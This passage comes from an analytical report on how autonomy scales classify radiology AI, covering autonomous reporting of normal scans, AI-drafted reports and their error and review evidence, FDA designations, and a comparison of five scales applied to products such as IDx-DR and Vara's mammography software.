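The GP figure comes from *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024), a study of 522 X-rays. Several of its authors worked for the company that makes the software. The 45% comes from a comparison of ChestLink with 82,761 British reports, described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. Definitions differ, and Nash and colleagues want the profession or regulators to agree on one before anyone deploys the software. Even so, screening and GP referrals look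 like much better places to start than a hospital ward.

Closing 60% of scans saves less than 60% of the reading time, because normal scans are the quickest to read. In PRAIM, radiologists took 16 seconds to read a mammogram tagged "normal" and 30 seconds to read one without a tag. At those speeds, closing 59,594 of the 100,000 mammograms in the example would save about 44% of the reading time. A department whose main problem is that urgent cases wait too long could use triage software instead.

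Radiologists would also be left with the harder cases. Nash and colleagues expect more fatigue, and worry that people who rarely see a normal X-ray will lose confidence in calling one normal. Trainees also need to see many normal images to build that confidence. The suggested remedy is to return a random sample of the closed X-rays to radiologists' lists. This would use up part of the time saved but would also provide the audit that autonomous reporting needs.

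Nash and colleagues cite a Royal College of Radiologists survey on patients' views, in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI. Some respondents might change their minds with better information, and they were not asked to choose between a result from software today and one from a radiologist in a month. For now, Nash and colleagues propose labelling AI-generated reports, telling patients who is responsible for the result, and letting the patient's doctor ask a radiologist to look at the X-ray.

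## Where do AI-drafted radiology reports fit on the scales?

ChestLink issues finished reports, but only for chest X-rays that it classifies as clearly normal. Newer software also writes reports on abnormal scans, and a radiologist edits and signs each one. These draft reports are hard to place on the scales because the software may write almost the whole report while the radiologist officially makes every decision.

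### From image to text

Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital health system based in Chicago, built its own tool for drafting reports on all types of plain X-ray. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's two-part model. An image encoder divides the X-ray into 4,096 small squares and converts them into numbers that represent what the image shows. A text decoder, which is a small language model, then writes the report piece by piece, basing each piece on those numbers, the text it has already written and a short prompt.

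The picture combines the new X-ray with one earlier X-ray, so the draft can describe changes. The prompt gives the type of examination, the reason for it, the time since the earlier X-ray and the radiologist's name. The name presumably helps the model match that radiologist's usual wording.

A model trained this way learns what radiologists usually write as well as what images look like. It can therefore produce a fluent sentence that the image does not support, which researchers call a hallucination. Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, checked how much their drafting model relied on the image. The image clearly affected the model's suggestions, but so did the language patterns it had learned.

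Other tools use separate software to detect findings and to write the report. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes a product that takes findings from whichever AI models a practice has chosen and puts them into each radiologist's own template. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement tested at a Singapore hospital. Lunit's software looked for ten findings on chest X-rays, and DeepTek's Augmento displayed each one with a probability and a heat map. The radiologists accepted or rejected each finding, and Augmento put the accepted ones into a report. The radiologists had to type any other findings, such as a catheter or a bone lesion.

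Separating the steps makes a draft easier to check, because each statement comes from a finding the radiologist can look up on the image. It also limits the draft to what the detection software covers.

At Northwestern, the draft was usually ready three seconds after the software received the images. It appeared as a template in PowerScribe, the dictation program the radiologists already used. A radiologist who chose the template compared the text with the images, corrected it and signed. Pellegrini and colleagues tried a different method, in which the radiologist types and the software suggests the next words in grey. Pressing Tab accepts the suggestion, and continuing to type rejects it.

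### Drafts in live use

Northwestern's study is the main evidence from routine care. Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists used drafts for 11,980 X-rays. The researchers compared these with an equal number that the same radiologists had reported just before they started using the tool. Reports took an average of 160 seconds with a draft, 15.5% less than the 189 seconds without one. Radiologists who did not use the tool showed no such change over the period.

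The 29-second difference is a statistical estimate that adjusts for the radiologist and the type of X-ray. Huang and colleagues put the total time saved at just over 63 hours, or about 19 seconds per report.

Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or writing quality. Radiologists later added a correction or other addendum to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of the others. These counts are only partly reassuring, because someone has to notice a mistake before correcting it. In *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the usual error rate in radiology reports at 3–5%, far above the 0.1% that had addenda at Northwestern.

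The study was not randomised, and radiologists could choose when to use a draft. If they mostly used drafts that looked right, the time savings and the quality would both look better than if everyone had to use the drafts.

The researchers also tested whether the drafts could be used to identify urgent cases. Software searched the text of 97,651 drafts for an unexpected collapsed lung, without alerting anyone. It flagged 78 X-rays, and radiologists' reports confirmed a collapsed lung on 56 of them. According to the final reports, 33 patients had a collapsed lung that met the criteria for an urgent call, and the software flagged 24 of them. For most of the nine it missed, the radiologist had described the collapse as small, suspected or uncertain. The flags were ready in a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists notified the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes.

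This is triage work, and it uses the same text that a radiologist might edit later. The nine missed cases show the risk of editing that text, because each draft reported no significant collapsed lung, and a radiologist who relied on it would have repeated the mistake.

### How much time do drafts save?

Time savings vary widely between studies. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, tracked the eye movements of six trainee radiologists and two medical students in Aachen, Germany, as they reported bedside chest X-rays in three ways: writing free text, filling in a blank template, and correcting a template that AI had filled in. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, used chest CT scans, which take much longer to read, with simulated AI drafts that GPT-4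 had written from the original reports.

| Study | Readers and scans | Time per report without a draft | Time per report with a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Radiologists in routine care, 11,980 X-rays each way | 189 seconds | 160 seconds |
| Sridharan and colleagues | 8 radiologists, 1,054 chest X-rays | 2 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Khoobi and colleagues | 8 trainees and students, 35 chest X-rays | 88 seconds (free text), 37 seconds (blank template) | 25 seconds |
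| Acosta and colleagues | 3 readers, 20 chest CT scans | 573 seconds | 435 seconds |
| Pellegrini and colleagues | 3 radiologists, 50 chest X-rays | 114 seconds | 105 seconds |

In the Aachen study, the blank template alone saved 51 of the 63 seconds. The AI saved another 12 seconds on average, but this extra saving was not statistically significant for the more experienced trainees. Part of the time saved elsewhere may also come from replacing dictation with a form.

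The large time saving in Singapore has other possible explanations. The radiologists reported the same X-rays twice, first without AI and then with it, and a different computer system recorded the times in each session. In the second session, the software had also sorted the X-rays by urgency, so the radiologists knew which ones it rated normal.

In Pellegrini and colleagues' study, the time saving was not statistically significant overall and varied by radiologist. One accepted 68% of the suggestions and wrote 27% faster, while another accepted 41% and took slightly longer. Suggestions helped with reports that normally took a long time to write but gave no clear benefit for short ones.

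An AI draft can also add work. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, September 2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which AI drafted only the impression, the short conclusion at the end of a report. Radiologists took 18 seconds to edit the AI's version, compared with 12 seconds in the comparison without it, and changed about twice as many words.

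### What goes wrong in a draft

A draft can omit a finding that is on the image or include one that is not. It can also put a real finding on the wrong side of the body, misjudge how serious it is, or describe it as new when it was there last year.

Error rates depend heavily on the model. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* tested five models on chest X-rays from an emergency department. Four hallucinated in between 5.4% and 17.4% of reports, and the fifth, AIRead, in 0.3%. Reviewers had clinically significant disagreements with 5.6% of AIRead's reports and 13.3% of resident radiologists' reports on the same X-rays. A good model can therefore write better reports than a trainee, but a hospital cannot assume that any given product will.

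In a larger reader study that Huang, Zhu and Ni describe, radiologists gave 8,580 ratings each to AI reports and radiologists' reports on chest X-rays. They accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports. They judged that the AI had missed something in 18.5% of ratings, compared with 17.8% for the radiologists, and that it had reported something that was not there in 11.3%, compared with 9.7%.

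Huang, Zhu and Ni found 101 studies of AI-written medical reports and sorted them by the role of the AI:

- In 66 studies, the AI wrote the report and people evaluated it afterwards. The review calls this autonomous generation.
- In 15, clinicians used the AI's text while drafting.
- In 20, the AI edited or restructured findings or text that already existed.

Here, "autonomous" describes how the researchers produced the text. It does not mean that a patient received a report no doctor had checked. Most of this literature measures drafts before correction, so it gives little information about the reports patients would get. Only five of the 101 studies were prospective or done in real clinical work, and the reviewers judged none to be at low risk of bias. They rated the certainty of the evidence on safety and workload as very low. The review excluded preprints, so it may lag behind the newest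 models.

### How often do radiologists leave a mistake in?

The most important number for placing drafts on the scales is the share of wrong drafts that radiologists sign without correcting. Suppose software drafts 1,000 reports and 100 contain a serious mistake. If radiologists sign a fifth of those without correcting them, 20 wrong reports go out, and if they sign half, 50 do. Radiologists working alone would send out 40 at the usual error rate of about 4%. So the same software could make reporting safer or more dangerous, depending on how carefully radiologists check the drafts. This example leaves out any mistakes that radiologists add themselves.

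Acosta and colleagues came closest to measuring how many draft errors readers remove. They planted one to three errors in half of their simulated drafts. An experienced radiologist reviewed the signed reports and found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with drafts and 0.38 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper doesn't report how many planted errors were left in, but the published averages allow a rough bound. Over 30 reports, 0.27 comes to eight errors. If about 15 of those reports started from a faulty draft, the readers saw between 15 and 45 planted errors. At most eight of these survived as significant errors, so the readers removed at least about half, unless some of the planted errors were too minor to count.

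The study had only three readers, who knew they were taking part in an experiment. Several of its authors, including Pranav Rajpurkar, worked for a company that develops radiology AI.

Editing records provide indirect evidence. At Northwestern, radiologists typically made 31 word changes per 100 words in chest X-ray drafts and 63 in drafts for other X-rays. They were clearly editing most drafts before signing them, although many of the changes may have been stylistic. A quarter of the chest drafts had 16 or fewer changes per 100 words, which could mean that these drafts were good or that radiologists did not check them closely.

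In the Singapore study, radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings in 46.7% of cases but added a finding it had not flagged in only 3.1%. The software may have raised many false alarms and missed very little. But the same pattern would appear if radiologists checked the AI's findings without searching the rest of the image. Sridharan and colleagues measured time, not accuracy, so their study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

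Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A radiologist who reads "small nodule in the left lung" can check the left lung, but has to find the nodule unprompted if the draft doesn't mention it. Acosta and colleagues' software highlighted abnormal findings in the draft to make review easier, but it could not highlight findings that the draft left out.

In the Aachen study, by contrast, readers trusted the AI too little. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with a panel of experts, the AI alone scored 0.81. Readers who corrected its suggestions scored 0.71, and readers who wrote free text scored 0.58. The suggestions improved accuracy, but the readers correcting them also changed some correct answers to wrong ones. The researchers had told them that the AI was a "work in progress" and might make mistakes.

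Measuring uncorrected mistakes also requires agreement on what counts as a mistake. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed AI reports and original reports and found errors in both. At least two of them agreed on only 20% of corrections to the AI reports and 15% of corrections to the originals.

### What the FDA has allowed

Three companies have received FDA breakthrough device designations for software that drafts reports. Cognita's chest X-ray model received one by March 2026 and was reportedly the first generative AI model in radiology to do so (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). Aidoc's First Read followed in June and Harrison.ai's drafting software in November.

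FDA breakthrough designation is for devices that address an unmet medical need, and it can give a company quicker access to FDA staff during development and review, according to Iversen (2026, *Aidoc receives FDA breakthrough designation for AI radiology report drafting tool*). The FDA grants it before judging whether the product is safe and effective, so it is not permission to sell. Harrison.ai says that only 16% of breakthrough devices have gone on to receive marketing authorisation.

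*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company press release, states that Harrison.ai's drafting software is for investigational use only. It reports that drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study and, in a separate internal test, contained 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. It does not report how many abnormalities the radiologist found but the drafts missed, which a hospital would need to know before letting radiologists rely on the drafts.

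Hospitals are already using such software on real patients in research. *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026), a press digest from the Connecticut Hospital Association, reported in June that the FDA had authorised none of the main drafting tools. Radiology practices were using them in studies approved by ethics boards, and Hartford HealthCare planned to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units. Northwestern's study also had ethics board approval. Since then, the FDA does not appear to have authorised any software that drafts full reports from images.

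The position in Europe is less clear because many notified bodies, rather than a single agency, issue certificates. The certificates for ChestLink and Vara's software do not cover drafting a report on an abnormal scan.

Drafting software also fits poorly into the four US device types for radiology. Detection software may not recommend a diagnosis, but a report normally ends with one. First Read would write preliminary text on more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026). A company would need evidence on far more findings than a typical clearance covers. Yi and colleagues note that regulators did not design the current rules for generative software.

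### Level 5 output, level 2 sign-off

On DeepTek's scale, an AI-drafted report belongs at level 5 or level 2, depending on whether it is classified by what the software produces or by how the report is signed off. On the Spanish scale, it would be at level 1, where the radiologist approves all of the software's recommendations.

Level 2 is the better answer on the DeepTek scale, because the patient receives nothing until a radiologist has signed. The level 5 description fits what the software produces, but that text has no effect until someone adopts it. Even so, "level 2" covers very different ways of working:

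| What the radiologist does | Role of the draft | Closest DeepTek level |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the images, reaches a conclusion, then opens the draft | Saves typing and offers a second opinion | 2 |
| Reads the draft, then checks it against the images | Shapes the radiologist's first impression | 2, with a weaker check |
| Signs within seconds, with little or no look at the images | Becomes the report unless something looks wrong | 3 in practice |

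In the first way of working, the radiologist still does all the reading, so it protects the patient best and saves the least time. Software could enforce this by hiding the draft until the radiologist has recorded an opinion, much as Vara's safety net does with its alerts. The second way makes more use of the draft, but the radiologist starts from the software's conclusion. In the third, the software's interpretation stands unless the radiologist overrides it, which is how DeepTek defines level 3. If the radiologist uses the third way only for normal scans, it is close to level 2 on the Spanish scale, where normal reports are based on the software's prediction.

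Speed alone does not show which of these is happening. In Singapore, radiologists finished reports on X-rays that the software rated normal in a median of 12 seconds, and a quarter of them in eight seconds or less. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which radiologists took 13.1 seconds to read a normal one without AI and 10.8 seconds with it. An experienced radiologist may need only a few seconds to recognise a normal chest, so 12 seconds is compatible with a proper look, though eight seconds leaves less time for one.

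The level could also differ from one report to the next. A radiologist might study a complicated scan for five minutes and later, at the end of a shift, approve a normal one in five seconds using the same software. J3016 would give both reports the same level, because its levels describe what the designers intend. That keeps the label stable, but a patient can't learn from it how carefully a doctor looked at the scan.

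### Does the signature keep a person in charge?

Developers and many radiologists see the signature as the main safeguard. *Clinical AI in Radiology*, a review, argues that if radiologists review and edit the output before it enters the patient's record, they remain responsible and the AI remains assistive. Huang and colleagues compare a draft to a trainee's report, which a senior radiologist checks and corrects. Hospitals have long relied on this practice. The evidence from Northwestern also supports having radiologists check drafts, since reviewers found no loss of quality.

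In the Chinese study reported in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists edited AI drafts, and a senior radiologist then revised and finalised them. Reviewers gave the junior radiologists' reports an average quality score of 4.36 with drafts and 4.12 without. But most departments considering drafts want to save radiologists' time, and may not want to pay for two readers.

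The comparison with trainees has a weakness. A senior radiologist learns over months which trainees miss small fractures and which overcall pneumonia, and a trainee who is unsure can say so. An AI draft reads as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that confident language could strengthen automation bias, which is already strong in mammography, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

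In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, the radiologist Nina Kottler warns that AI can change how suspicious a radiologist is without the radiologist realising it. A radiologist affected this way would look at the images, see what the draft led them to expect, and sign in good faith. According to Hall, Aidoc acknowledges the risk of errors and automation bias and points to the radiologist's final approval as the protection. But automation bias weakens that protection, so Aidoc's answer is incomplete.

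Workload may gradually turn the radiologist's signature into a formality. Yi and colleagues note that a radiologist in a busy practice may produce more than 100 reports in a shift. If each draft saves 30 seconds, a department could use the 50 minutes saved per shift for harder cases or for 20 more reports. Once managers plan for the extra reports, a radiologist who reads every scan from scratch will fall behind colleagues who trust the drafts. The studies so far were too short to show whether this happens.

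Better design could make the radiologist's signature mean more. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes that software draft conclusions only from findings that a radiologist has confirmed or that link to evidence. The screen would show the source of each statement, such as a measurement, an earlier report or an AI model, and flag unsupported claims. This would help more with false statements than with omissions, because the screen can't show a source for a finding that isn't in the report.

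A hospital could also test its radiologists by occasionally planting a known error in a draft, with a second check to stop the faulty report from reaching a patient. The share of these errors they caught would directly measure how well their review before signing protects patients. Radiologists might resent the test, and it would use some of the time the drafts save.

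## Do the scales agree on what the clinician does?

The scales agree on the lowest level, where a clinician looks at all the data and makes every decision. They differ once software handles some cases alone. Some of these differences are only in numbering, but each scale also leaves out some part of the clinician's job, so translating a level from one scale to another often involves guesswork.

### Looking, monitoring, stepping in and signing

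The table compares five scales. "Not stated" means that the scale's definitions leave the point open.

| Scale | Who looks at the data | Who monitors the system | Backup, and how fast they must act | Who signs | First level where a result stands without a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitterman, Aerts and Mak | Clinician at levels 1 and 2, software from level 3 | Not stated by level | Clinician at level 3, nobody at levels 4 and 5; no time given | Not stated | Level 3 |
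| AMA taxonomy | Clinician for assistive software, software alone at the autonomous levels | Clinician reviews performance at autonomous level III | Clinician, before the action at level II and during it at level III | Clinician for assistive software, nobody required at the autonomous levels | Autonomous level I |
| DeepTek scale | Radiologist up to level 2, then mainly software | Radiologist at level 2, not stated at levels 3 and 4 | Radiologist at levels 3 and 4; no time given | Radiologist up to level 2, not stated at levels 3 and 4 | Level 3 |
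| Dental scale | Dentist up to level 3, then mainly software | Dentist up to level 4, the institution at level 5 | Dentist, at once at level 3 and at checkpoints at level 4 | Dentist approves outputs at level 2 and the plan at level 3, not stated above | Level 4 |
| Spanish scale | Radiologist for every scan up to level 1, fewer at levels 2 and 3, none at level 4 | Radiologist, periodically, at levels 2 and 3 | Radiologist, for the cases software passes on; no time given | Radiologist, for the scans they check | Level 2, for normal scans |

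"Monitoring" covers two jobs. A dentist watching a robot at level 3 of the dental scale can stop a mistake as it happens. The periodic supervision on the Spanish scale can reveal a pattern of mistakes but comes too late to stop them. At autonomous level III, the AMA expects doctors to review the software's performance, typically over several actions, although they can also interrupt a single action.

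The scales give the least guidance on how fast the backup must act. The AMA requires a "reasonable opportunity" to cancel an action at autonomous level II, but does not define "reasonable". In their checklist for hospitals, Morales Santos and colleagues usefully ask whether interrupting the AI aborts the process or passes control to the radiologist. If the software that clears 545 of 1,000 chest X-rays stopped working on a Friday night, those 545 would wait if the process aborted, or be added to the workload of a radiologist on duty if control passed over.

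Bitterman, Aerts and Mak discuss liability instead of signatures. They hold the clinician liable at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, they want liability to depend on whether the AI caused the error or the clinician made it after stepping in as backup. To apply that rule, a hospital would need a record of when the clinician took over and what the software had already decided.

The last column of the table does not separate interpreting a result from deciding what to do about it. At the AMA's autonomous level I, no doctor interprets the data, but a doctor still accepts or rejects the recommendation. AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) required a doctor's interpretation and report for augmentative software, such as a program that estimates blood flow in a coronary artery. The AMA's new summary table makes that requirement "conditional", because a doctor may use the number during another service. A measurement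 can therefore now be used in a patient's care without a separate interpretation, even when the software is classed as augmentative.

On the dental scale, software first acts at level 3, while the dentist watches. Level 4 is the first level at which results go out without anyone checking them at the time.

### Four products on five scales

The next table places four products on each scale. The AMA entries for mammogram marks and retinal screening follow the association's own examples. Most of the other entries apply a scale's definitions to a product that the scale's designers did not classify. Where a product fits more than one level, the table shows each of them.

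| Scale | Marks on a mammogram | Triage alert for brain haemorrhage | Autonomous retinal screening | Autonomous reporting of normal mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitterman, Aerts and Mak | 1 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |
| AMA taxonomy | Assistive | Assistive or augmentative | Autonomous I | Autonomous I, II or III |
| DeepTek scale | 2 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |
| Dental scale | 1 or 2 | 1 or 3 | 2, 4 or 5 | 4 |
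| Spanish scale | 0.1 or 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The scales agree most on software that marks mammograms. A radiologist reads every mammogram and decides what each mark means, so all five scales put the software near the bottom, though at levels ranging from 0.1 to 2. On the DeepTek scale, level 1 covers only storing, displaying and adjusting images, so software that helps with interpretation starts at level 2. The Spanish scale puts the first-generation software at 0.1 and a modern deep-learning program at 1, although the radiologist does the same work with both.

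### A triage alert

With a haemorrhage alert, as with the marks, the radiologist still reads every scan. The alert recommends which scan to read first, so it fits level 2, clinical decision support, on Bitterman, Aerts and Mak's scale. DeepTek's *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* also lists automatic prioritisation as a level 2 task.

Under the AMA taxonomy, the alert is assistive if reviewers see it as only drawing attention to a scan that is "suggestive of" a bleed. If they count "suspected bleed" as a category that contributes to the patient's care, the alert could be augmentative, and its developer would have to show that it is clinically meaningful.

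The dental scale gives the oddest result, because it puts software that reorders a radiologist's queue at the same level as a robot guiding a drill. Shujaat lists alerts at level 1, where the software cannot commit any action, and rules out automatic changes to the system at level 2. A program that sends the radiologist a message is therefore at level 1, but one that moves the scan up the queue by itself is above level 2. Level 3 is the nearest fit, though a clinician is supposed to start each task at that level and no radiologist starts the triage. Shujaat wrote the scale for dentistry but included scheduling and other workflow tasks, so it is fair to apply the definitions to triage.

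Morales Santos and colleagues describe level 2 of the Spanish scale as "automated triage of normal cases", meaning that software reports normal scans and no radiologist checks them. A haemorrhage alert does not do this, so it belongs at level 1, though a reader searching the scale for "triage" might place it at level 2.

### Retinal screening

IDx-DR reads retinal photographs without a clinician, but only for certain patients and with one type of camera. Its possible autonomy levels range from 2 to 5.

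On Bitterman, Aerts and Mak's scale, the software is at level 3 or 4 depending on who counts as a backup. A family doctor usually cannot read a retinal photograph, so no clinician in the room can replace the software's reading, which suggests level 4. But an eye specialist examines the patient when the photographs are unusable, and if that specialist counts as the backup, the software is at level 3.

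*Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* places IDx-DR higher, at full automation, the most advanced level. That is hard to defend on a graded scale, because the paper's own criteria for setting a level include the specific context in which an algorithm works, and IDx-DR's context is very narrow. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak reserve level 5 for software that works in any medical setting, and each new field and population would need its own clinical evaluation.

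DeepTek's level 3 fits the product well because the software decides alone under predefined conditions. Its handling of unusable images looks more like level 4, where a person steps in only when the software requests it. But in the paper, level 4 systems are expected to work independently of conditions, so a test tied to one camera doesn't qualify.

On the dental scale, IDx-DR could be at level 2, because it outputs a recommendation and a doctor makes the referral. But level 2 relies on a clinician who can interpret the output and reject it, and a family doctor has little basis for rejecting a reading of the retina. Level 4 fits better if the task is to issue the result. Someone could even argue for level 5, since Shujaat gives remote screening units as an example of a level 5 domain, although the hypothetical unit in the paper also provides treatment.

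The Spanish scale's definitions place the software at level 3, although the scale was not written for eye photographs. The software is at this level because it covers one condition, its normal and abnormal results are issued without a specialist's reading, and a person takes the cases it cannot settle. It cannot reach level 4, which requires software that interprets images for all indications.

The AMA avoids most of this by putting the test at autonomous level I. Before the 2026 revision, its table listed retinal imaging only as "autonomous".

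### Normal mammograms

Vara's software looks like an exact match for level 2 on the Spanish scale, where the software closes normal scans for one indication.

Ungureanu and colleagues reproduce the scale but expect the radiologist to describe the normal cases too. Vara's certificate removes that step, so its software goes beyond their level 2. It does not fit their level 3 well either, because it does not propose diagnoses for the abnormal scans. Ungureanu and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that software at levels 1 and 2 was already common in mammography, including for picking out normal images. In PRAIM, radiologists still read those images. A programme could stop having radiologists read them and remain at level 2 on the original scale.

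Morales Santos and colleagues want any software from level 2 upward to undergo accuracy checks, validation and thorough evaluation before hospitals rely on it. Vara's software has its certificate but no large published trial of this use, so it works at level 2 without all the validation that Morales Santos and colleagues want at that level. A hospital that saw only the level number could easily assume that the software had that validation.

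On Bitterman, Aerts and Mak's scale, the software is at level 4 if backup means a clinician who can catch a mistake on a particular closed scan, since there is none. It is at level 3 if backup includes radiologists taking over the whole site when its monitoring figures drift. A patient whose cancer the software missed would probably find level 4 more accurate. The software also matches parts of two DeepTek levels, because it works under set conditions, as at level 3, and refers cases to radiologists, as at level 4. The dental scale's level 4 fits more easily, because software at that level works alone in a narrow domain and passes exceptions to a clinician.

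The AMA level would depend on the post room as much as the algorithm:

- At level I, a clinician must accept the recommendation that the woman needs no further tests.
- At level II, the result goes out unless someone cancels it in time.
- At level III, the software sends the result automatically and a clinician reviews how well the process is working.

A screening programme could switch between these without changing a line of the software that reads the mammograms.

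*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal paper on automated decisions about patients, offers a simpler way to classify this product. It divides medical AI into assisting, partially automated and fully automated systems. A partially automated system makes the decision but asks for human input in certain instances. Software that closes normal mammograms fits this class easily, but so would software that closed 99% of all scans. A woman deciding whether to attend screening would want to know which of the two her programme used.

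### Ratings of authorised products

David Lyell's team at Macquarie University tried its three classes on real products. It found 49 devices that used machine learning, supported clinicians' decisions and had FDA authorisation by February 2020. Of these, 42 analysed images. Two of the researchers independently rated each product from its official description.

| Class | Products | Examples |
|---|---|---|
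| Assistive | 23 | Software that marks suspicious areas on images |
| Autonomous information | 12 | Software that measures organs or sharpens images |
| Autonomous decision | 14 | Triage alerts and IDx-DR |

Most of the 14 products in the top class were triage tools. Farah Magrabi, the second of the two raters, described this class as "AI decides in place of human expert" in a presentation to the International Medical Device Regulators Forum and used IDx-DR as the example (Magrabi, 2022).

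A haemorrhage alert and a retinal test therefore share the highest class, although a doctor reads every scan the alert flags and nobody reads the retinal photographs. The team classified software by who makes the decision on its own task, and a triage program chooses alone which scan needs attention first. This method is consistent, but a patient who saw "autonomous decision" on a triage product would get the wrong idea about who had read the scan.

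The ratings also depended on the wording of product descriptions. The researchers called a product assistive if its description stressed that the clinician made the final decision or limited how far anyone could rely on the output. Manufacturers write those descriptions, with the FDA's agreement, so two products that do the same job could be classed differently because one has a more cautious label.

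The two raters agreed very closely. Their intraclass correlation, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.97 for the level of autonomy. The products were also spread across the classes, so this was not the artificial agreement that appears when nearly everything belongs in one category. Two people assigning classes at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 36% of the products:

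(23/49)² + (12/49)² + (14/49)² ≈ 0.36

That is much better evidence than exists for any of the five scales above. But the raters were on the team that devised the classes and had presumably discussed the hard cases. Hospital managers working from the written definitions might agree less often. The sample is also old, and the FDA has cleared hundreds more AI devices since.

The same researchers rated how far each product went through the steps of a clinician's reasoning. Four products improved the presentation of data, 14 analysed it, 29 selected a decision and two carried one out. More than half of the products therefore produced a decision, but many of those needed a clinician to confirm it. For example, software that marks a spot on a mammogram has decided that the spot is suspicious, but the radiologist can dismiss the mark. Agreement on these steps was 0.70 (confidence interval 0.53 to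 0.82), lower than agreement on whether a clinician had to confirm the output.

Later studies have not settled on a common scale. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used their own classification to rate the surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) studied where FDA-cleared software for medical images is intended to enter the doctor's workflow, for instance whether it sorts cases before a doctor reads them or interprets the images without a doctor.

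Some systems are described in too little detail to be placed on any scale. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* applied Sheridan's ten levels to 43 studies of hospital software and could assign a level to only 24. Three were at level 4, ten at level 5 and 11 at level 7. These were research systems, not authorised devices, and only four of the 43 studies reported a system in use.

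### What the numbers rank

The scales disagree mainly because they rank different things. Some levels are ordered by the clinician's role, from reading everything to having no role. Others are ordered by the breadth of the task, from one disease to all of medicine. A few are ordered by technical progress, so a higher level means newer technology or one more task that software can do.

Most of the scales change what they measure partway up. On Bitterman, Aerts and Mak's scale, the step from level 3 to level 4 changes the clinician's role, and the step from level 4 to level 5 widens the task. The Spanish scale measures technical progress from level 0.1 to level 1, then the radiologist's role up to level 3. Level 4 changes both the radiologist's role and the breadth of the task.

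The DeepTek scale ranks technical progress up to level 2, then the radiologist's role, then technical progress again at level 5, which adds the written report. The AMA ranks the software's output below the autonomous levels and the doctor's chance to intervene within them. The dental scale combines several factors, including who has authority, how closely the dentist supervises and how risky the task is. Shujaat warns that these factors do not always increase together.

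A single number cannot solve this. IDx-DR checks for one disease without a doctor reading the images, while Aidoc's First Read would draft text on more than 100 chest X-ray findings, all of which a radiologist would check. IDx-DR is more autonomous when ranked by the clinician's role, but First Read is far ahead on breadth. A scale that uses both criteria needs a rule for which matters more, and none of the five provides one.

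Companies often narrow the task so they can remove the doctor. IDx-DR excludes people who already have a retinopathy diagnosis, and Vara's certificate excludes women with symptoms. This moves a product up the ranking by independence and down the ranking by breadth, so retinal screening and normal mammograms are hard to place.

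## Where does the comparison with driving fail?

Most of the medical scales take their numbering from J3016, but hospitals differ from roads in ways that change what the numbers mean. Defenders of the comparison can at least partly answer some of the objections. The hardest to answer applies to any scale that gives a product a single number.

### Time to ask for help

A level 3 car that reaches its limits needs a person to take over almost at once. UN Regulation 157 requires the system to allow at least 10 seconds for the handover. Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues say the usual expectation is a "sufficient" time window, which doesn't specify how long a distracted driver needs. If nobody responds, the car may stop in its lane, which is dangerous on a motorway.

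Handing control back to a human has caused carmakers a lot of trouble, but it is one of the safer features of medical software because a scan can usually wait. If software cannot classify a chest X-ray, a radiologist can open it an hour later and see the same image the software analysed, whereas a driver who has stopped watching the road first has to work out where the other cars are. IDx-DR, ChestLink and Vara's product all rely on this kind of handover. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes software that takes an average of 2.8 minutes to return a result. That is too slow for driving, but for most non-emergency scans the result is ready before the radiologist opens the images.

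Defenders of the comparison can point out that some medical work is as urgent as driving. A robot drilling into bone is much more like a car than mammography software is. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* notes that a pause may be acceptable in a low-risk task but may require an immediate handover during surgery. It recommends that studies report routine confirmation separately from urgent rescue.

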